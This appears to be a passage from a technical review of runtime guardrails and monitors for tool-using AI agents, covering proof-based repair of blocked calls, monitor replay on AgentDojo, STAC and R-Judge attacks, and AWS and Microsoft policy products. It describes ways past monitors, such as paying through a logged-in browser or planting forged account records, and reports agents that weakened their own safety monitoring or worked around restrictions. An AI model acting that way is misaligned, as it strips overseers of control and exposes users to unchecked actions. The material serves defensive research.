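Many refusals should not lead to a second attempt, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is less poor than it looks. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals from both versions by what would have fixed them.

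| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool of its own instead of, usually, one on the customer's phone | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, or 21%, the right response was to leave the action alone, so designing a guardrail to maximise recoveries would reward the wrong behaviour there. Soteria's worklist instead helps by still showing the agent the remaining steps of a verified plan after a block.

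### Repairing a call with a proof

If the guardrail only explains why it blocked an action, the agent's model has to find the fix. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a fix without the model. In their example, an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The search changes the 70 to 40, which brings the total to exactly 100, and returns the new call with a proof that the policy allows it.

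In general, the search looks for new arguments x′ such that

∃ x′ ∈ C . EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

Here x stands for the original arguments, C for a list of up to 32 candidate edits, and D for LeanGuard's decision. EditOK defines which edits preserve what the user wanted. Lean tries the candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove. The repaired call must still pass the ordinary check before it runs, because the records may have changed in the meantime.

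EditOK matters as much as the proof, which shows only that the call satisfies the policy and EditOK. Someone has to define EditOK correctly for each kind of action. For example, cutting a payment from 70 to 40 is sensible if the user wanted to add as much as possible to a savings account, but it is a mistake if the payment is for a 70-unit bill, which would stay partly unpaid.

Sankar and colleagues tried the search on the 252 refusals caused by argument values. They had candidate edits for 205 of these, and Lean proved a repair for 88. Most repairs were simple. In 64 cases the repair sent the refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. When the search found no repair, a valid one might still have existed outside the list of candidates.

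The search took a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70, but processing a file of up to 416 recorded refusals took 43–50 seconds, nearly all of it spent loading Lean and its mathematics library. A live service would therefore have to keep Lean loaded between calls.

The test ran offline on recorded refusals, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it solved the task in 16 of those 22. It solved only 7 of the other 66. The repairs resemble the fixes that successful agents find, but nobody knows in how many of those 66 cases a repair would have turned a failure into a success. The customer might have rejected the repair in some of them.

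### Short tasks and long ones

Writing a policy takes up a smaller share of the total time when a task is longer. Spending a minute on a new policy for every short request, such as a balance check, would make little sense. Reviewed rules suit a stream of short requests better, because the few hours people spent on each of Soteria's rule sets would be spread over every later request.

Evaluation time grows with the number of calls but stays small at 53 milliseconds per check, so 100 checks add about five seconds. A guard that takes 6.3 seconds per call would add more than ten minutes.

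The cost of a model-based check can also rise from one call to the next if the guard rereads the whole record each time. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens to the trajectory. Over 50 steps, a guard that reads each step once processes 50,000 tokens, while one that starts from the beginning at every step processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000

ShieldAgent avoids some of this work by storing intermediate results from earlier steps, and DreamGuard avoids it with a memory of fixed size.

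Longer tasks also give a guardrail more chances to block something. With 2.16 blocks per Toolathlon task and 7.2–10.7 seconds for each new proposal, retries add roughly 16–23 seconds per task for Sapien's agents. Writing the policy takes 148 seconds, so speeding up that step in a system like Sapien would save more time than reducing retries. Preventing wrong blocks still matters, because a single block on the only correct action can make the whole task fail.

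## How well the results carry over to attacks and real use

Even a check that runs in a millisecond and always counts correctly protects only the payments that pass through it. The guarantees behind fixed programs, task-specific policies and verified plans all depend on three assumptions: every consequential action passes through the monitor, the facts the monitor reads are true, and the tools do what their descriptions say.

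### The assumptions applied to the payments assistant

Suppose the assistant may send Dana at most $500 a day, and a monitor checks every call to the payment tool. If the assistant can also use a browser where the user is logged in to the bank, it can send Dana $5,000 through the bank's website. The monitor never receives a payment call, so its running total stays at zero, and the cap fails even though the program enforcing it works exactly as proved. To prevent this, the operator has to block payments that bypass the monitor, for instance by giving the bank credentials only to the payment tool.

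An agent may get around a restriction even when nobody is attacking it. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Both reports are good evidence that restrictions need to be enforced outside the agent, where the agent cannot change them.

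False facts cause a different failure. If the payment log is missing the $250 that Dana received this morning, the monitor will allow another $500 and she will receive $750. The same can happen if Dana has two accounts and the monitor counts them as two recipients. A fail-closed design doesn't help, because the lookup succeeds with no sign that the result is wrong.

A tool can also behave differently from its description. Suppose the payment tool silently retries after a timeout. The monitor approves one transfer of $300 and adds $300 to the total, but the tool sends the money twice and Dana receives $600. Soteria's monitor compares each result with the tool's contract, so it could catch this if the tool reported both transfers, but only after the money had been sent. If the tool reported only one transfer, the result would pass the comparison.

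### Shell commands and harmful messages

A check on arguments works only if the arguments show what the action will do. A payment call has a recipient and an amount, but a command shell, which runs any text command on a computer, has only the command itself. The same effect can be achieved with countless different commands, and a command that starts a script the agent wrote earlier may not show what the script does. A rule that searches for suspicious words will miss some harmful commands and block some harmless ones. It also cannot keep a running total for Dana, because no field holds the amount. For these reasons, LeanGuard stopped all shell commands, and Tiffany and colleagues switched off a tool that runs arbitrary Python.

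An operator can limit what a command can reach instead of trying to interpret it. If a sandbox (a closed-off environment) has no bank credentials and no route to the bank, no command run inside it can send money, however the agent words it. But if the sandbox let the shell reach the bank, it could not allow a $50 transfer while blocking a $5,000 one. The operator therefore needs both a sandbox that keeps the shell away from the bank and a separate payment tool whose arguments the monitor can check.

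The assistant can also do harm without calling a tool. It might tell the user that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the user might then pay the wrong account themselves. Catching a false statement requires a check that reads the assistant's messages and judges whether they are true, which reintroduces the misses and false blocks of a trained judge. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien also depended on the meaning of text, though usually text inside a permitted message or file.

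### Replaying recorded attacks through MonPoly

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how many attacks a few general rules can detect. They replayed existing recordings rather than running agents, and checked them with MonPoly, an established monitor for a temporal logic that can also express time limits and refer to data. For example, a rule can require that the user approved a particular payment within the last 24 hours.

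They wrote five simpler rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending information out, and changing settings or controlling a device. The rule for money is

□ ∀a . ( financial(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Software assigned each tool to a type by looking for words such as "transfer" or "delete" in its name, and recognised approvals in the same way.

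The recordings came from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. STAC has 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one. R-Judge has 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o agent | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The set has no harmless runs |
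| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

On AgentDojo, the rules for money, outgoing information and settings produced all the detections. In the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Most of the STAC attacks that the rules missed ended in actions outside the five types, such as changes to a calendar or a spam filter. Most unsafe R-Judge records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which rules about types of action cannot detect.

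A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. Some of the early alarms may have come from a legitimate step in the user's own task rather than from the attack, because the rules fire on any unapproved payment or email.

The false alarms did not come from errors in MonPoly. On STAC, three other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 attacks, and one of them has a machine-checked proof that it evaluates rules correctly. Sorting tools by name introduced some errors. The software fully matched human labels for 47 of 54 tool names. The share of harmless AgentDojo runs flagged ranged from 26% to 44%, depending on the sorting method.

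### What the recordings leave out

The false alarms arise mainly because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can never approve an action. "Approved" is therefore always false, and each rule in effect flags every action of its type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In STAC, the user can reply during the task, but only three of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

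None of the three sets records real times either, so nobody can use them to test a daily cap or an approval that expires. Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules on short logs they wrote themselves, and MonPoly gave the right answers. For example, it accepted a 12-hour-old consent and rejected a 48-hour-old one. This shows only that the logic can express such rules.

In recordings from τ-bench, where a user is present to give approval, the user gave permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 trajectories (52.5%). But τ-bench has no attackers, so a better test of multi-step policies would combine its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. That test would also need fuller records. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording 12 fields for every event, including the time, the approval, the session and the state before and after.

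The banking recordings contain enough information for one rule that depends on history. It flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule about money, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it detected 70.0% of successful attacks instead of 79.2%. Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, it raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general rule.

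However, the rule relies on a history that an attacker can partly write. When the researchers added one line of text that imitated an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the imitation records they tried got past the new rule, which detected just as many attacks as the old one with no additional false alarms. It would still fail if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

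The two versions of the rule gave identical results on the original recordings. A secure rule and an insecure one can therefore get the same benchmark score unless the tests include attacks on the monitor as well as the agent.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | Kekatos and colleagues' replay | Whether a rule flags a known run | What the agent does after a block |
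| Live runs | LeanGuard on τ²-bench and DTap | Effects on task success and on the attacks tried | Resistance to attacks nobody tried |
| Worst-case analysis of a hijacked agent | Tiffany and colleagues' test of Sapien | Which attack goals the policy leaves possible | How often an attacker can hijack the agent |
| Adaptive attack | Cardei and colleagues' automated attacker | That a weakness exists, if the attacker finds one | That no weakness exists, if the attacker fails |

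Testing guardrails on recorded calls costs little, and every guardrail in a comparison receives exactly the same calls. This helps find badly written rules, but the scores may mislead because a real agent would react to being blocked.

Live runs capture those reactions, so they are the best way to measure usefulness. Their security results, however, depend on which system the attacker targeted. DTap's automated attacker, for example, tuned its attacks against a stand-in agent, not LeanGuard. A defence can do much worse when the planted text is written to get past it, as Progent's results on ReplanInject suggest.

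A worst-case analysis does not rely on the agent to resist attacks, so its results should stay relevant when attackers find better ways to mislead the model. But it covers only the goals the researchers listed, and it can miss some permitted routes to those goals.

An adaptive attacker changes its approach after each failure, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the attacker had few attempts. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 attempts Cardei and colleagues allowed would fail.

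None of these tests shows how a guardrail would perform with a realistic mix of work and attacks, because researchers choose how many attacks to include. AgentDojo's GPT-4o recordings contain 6,680 usable runs with an attack and only 123 without one. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs and 100 of them contain a successful attack. At the rates that Kekatos and colleagues measured on AgentDojo, the five general rules would catch about 70 of the attacks but also flag about 29,300 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these rules to select runs for human review, but reviewers would have trouble keeping up with that many alarms.

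### Amazon's policies for agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a guardrail of this kind for general use in March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each tool request and checks it against rules written in the policy language Cedar and kept outside the agent's code. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits. AWS says the enforcement covers all tool traffic through the gateway, so customers still have to make sure that the agent can't reach its tools any other way.

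Customers can write rules in ordinary language and have a model convert them to Cedar. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a rule allowing "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500 becomes the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. The guide warns against vague words such as "reasonable" and unclear combinations such as "A or B and C", but even the clearly worded refund rule limits only the size of each refund, not the total.

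AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can limit totals. Its rules can count earlier events, add up amounts, or require a matching approval within the past hour. Dogwood can express a rule close to the cap on transfers to Dana, with two differences.

Dogwood's time windows are rolling and last at most 24 hours. If Dana received $500 at 6 p.m. on Monday, a rolling 24-hour cap would block a transfer at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that a calendar-day cap would allow. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that windows tied to the clock were still on Amazon's roadmap.

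More seriously, the history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. If Dana receives $250 in one session and the assistant proposes $300 in another, the second session starts from zero and the transfer passes. AWS warns customers that such limits apply within a session, not across all of a caller's sessions. A company that needs a daily cap would have to keep the total somewhere else, such as in the payment service.

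Amazon has since added ways to check content and to draft rules. In June 2026, it announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* that gateway rules could use checks for harmful content and exposure of sensitive information. These checks could catch some harm in an outgoing email, but they depend on judging what the text means.

AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released in preview in December, has a language model draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs. It then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would block, so reviewers can judge particular cases as well as finished code. Greenlight also blocks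 network destinations by default and can apply its rules in a sandbox, which helps with general tools such as a shell. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to check that its agents follow airline policies.

Greenlight's proofs depend on the same assumptions as the research systems. Analyst Frank Dickson, interviewed for CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that the proofs do not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified", and that a rule written for one spelling of a value misses another spelling.

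### Microsoft Foundry and the missing measurements

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* described guardrails that developers configure and Microsoft's Foundry platform applies while agents run. The underlying policy engine combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgements by language models. Microsoft also offers an automated attacker and evaluations for testing whether the controls work. A dashboard shows administrators which agents, models and tools violate company policy, for example by using an unapproved model.

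No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how many violations Amazon's or Microsoft's guardrails prevent, or how much permitted work they block. The closest evidence for Amazon is Vatsa and colleagues' test of model-written Cedar policies, but it did not cover Amazon's drafting service.

Customers can collect some of the missing evidence themselves. AWS lets them run a temporal policy in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. By reviewing the logged refusals, customers could estimate how often the policy would block permitted work. They would still need a live trial to find out what the agent does after a refusal, and a deliberate attack to find out what the policy misses.
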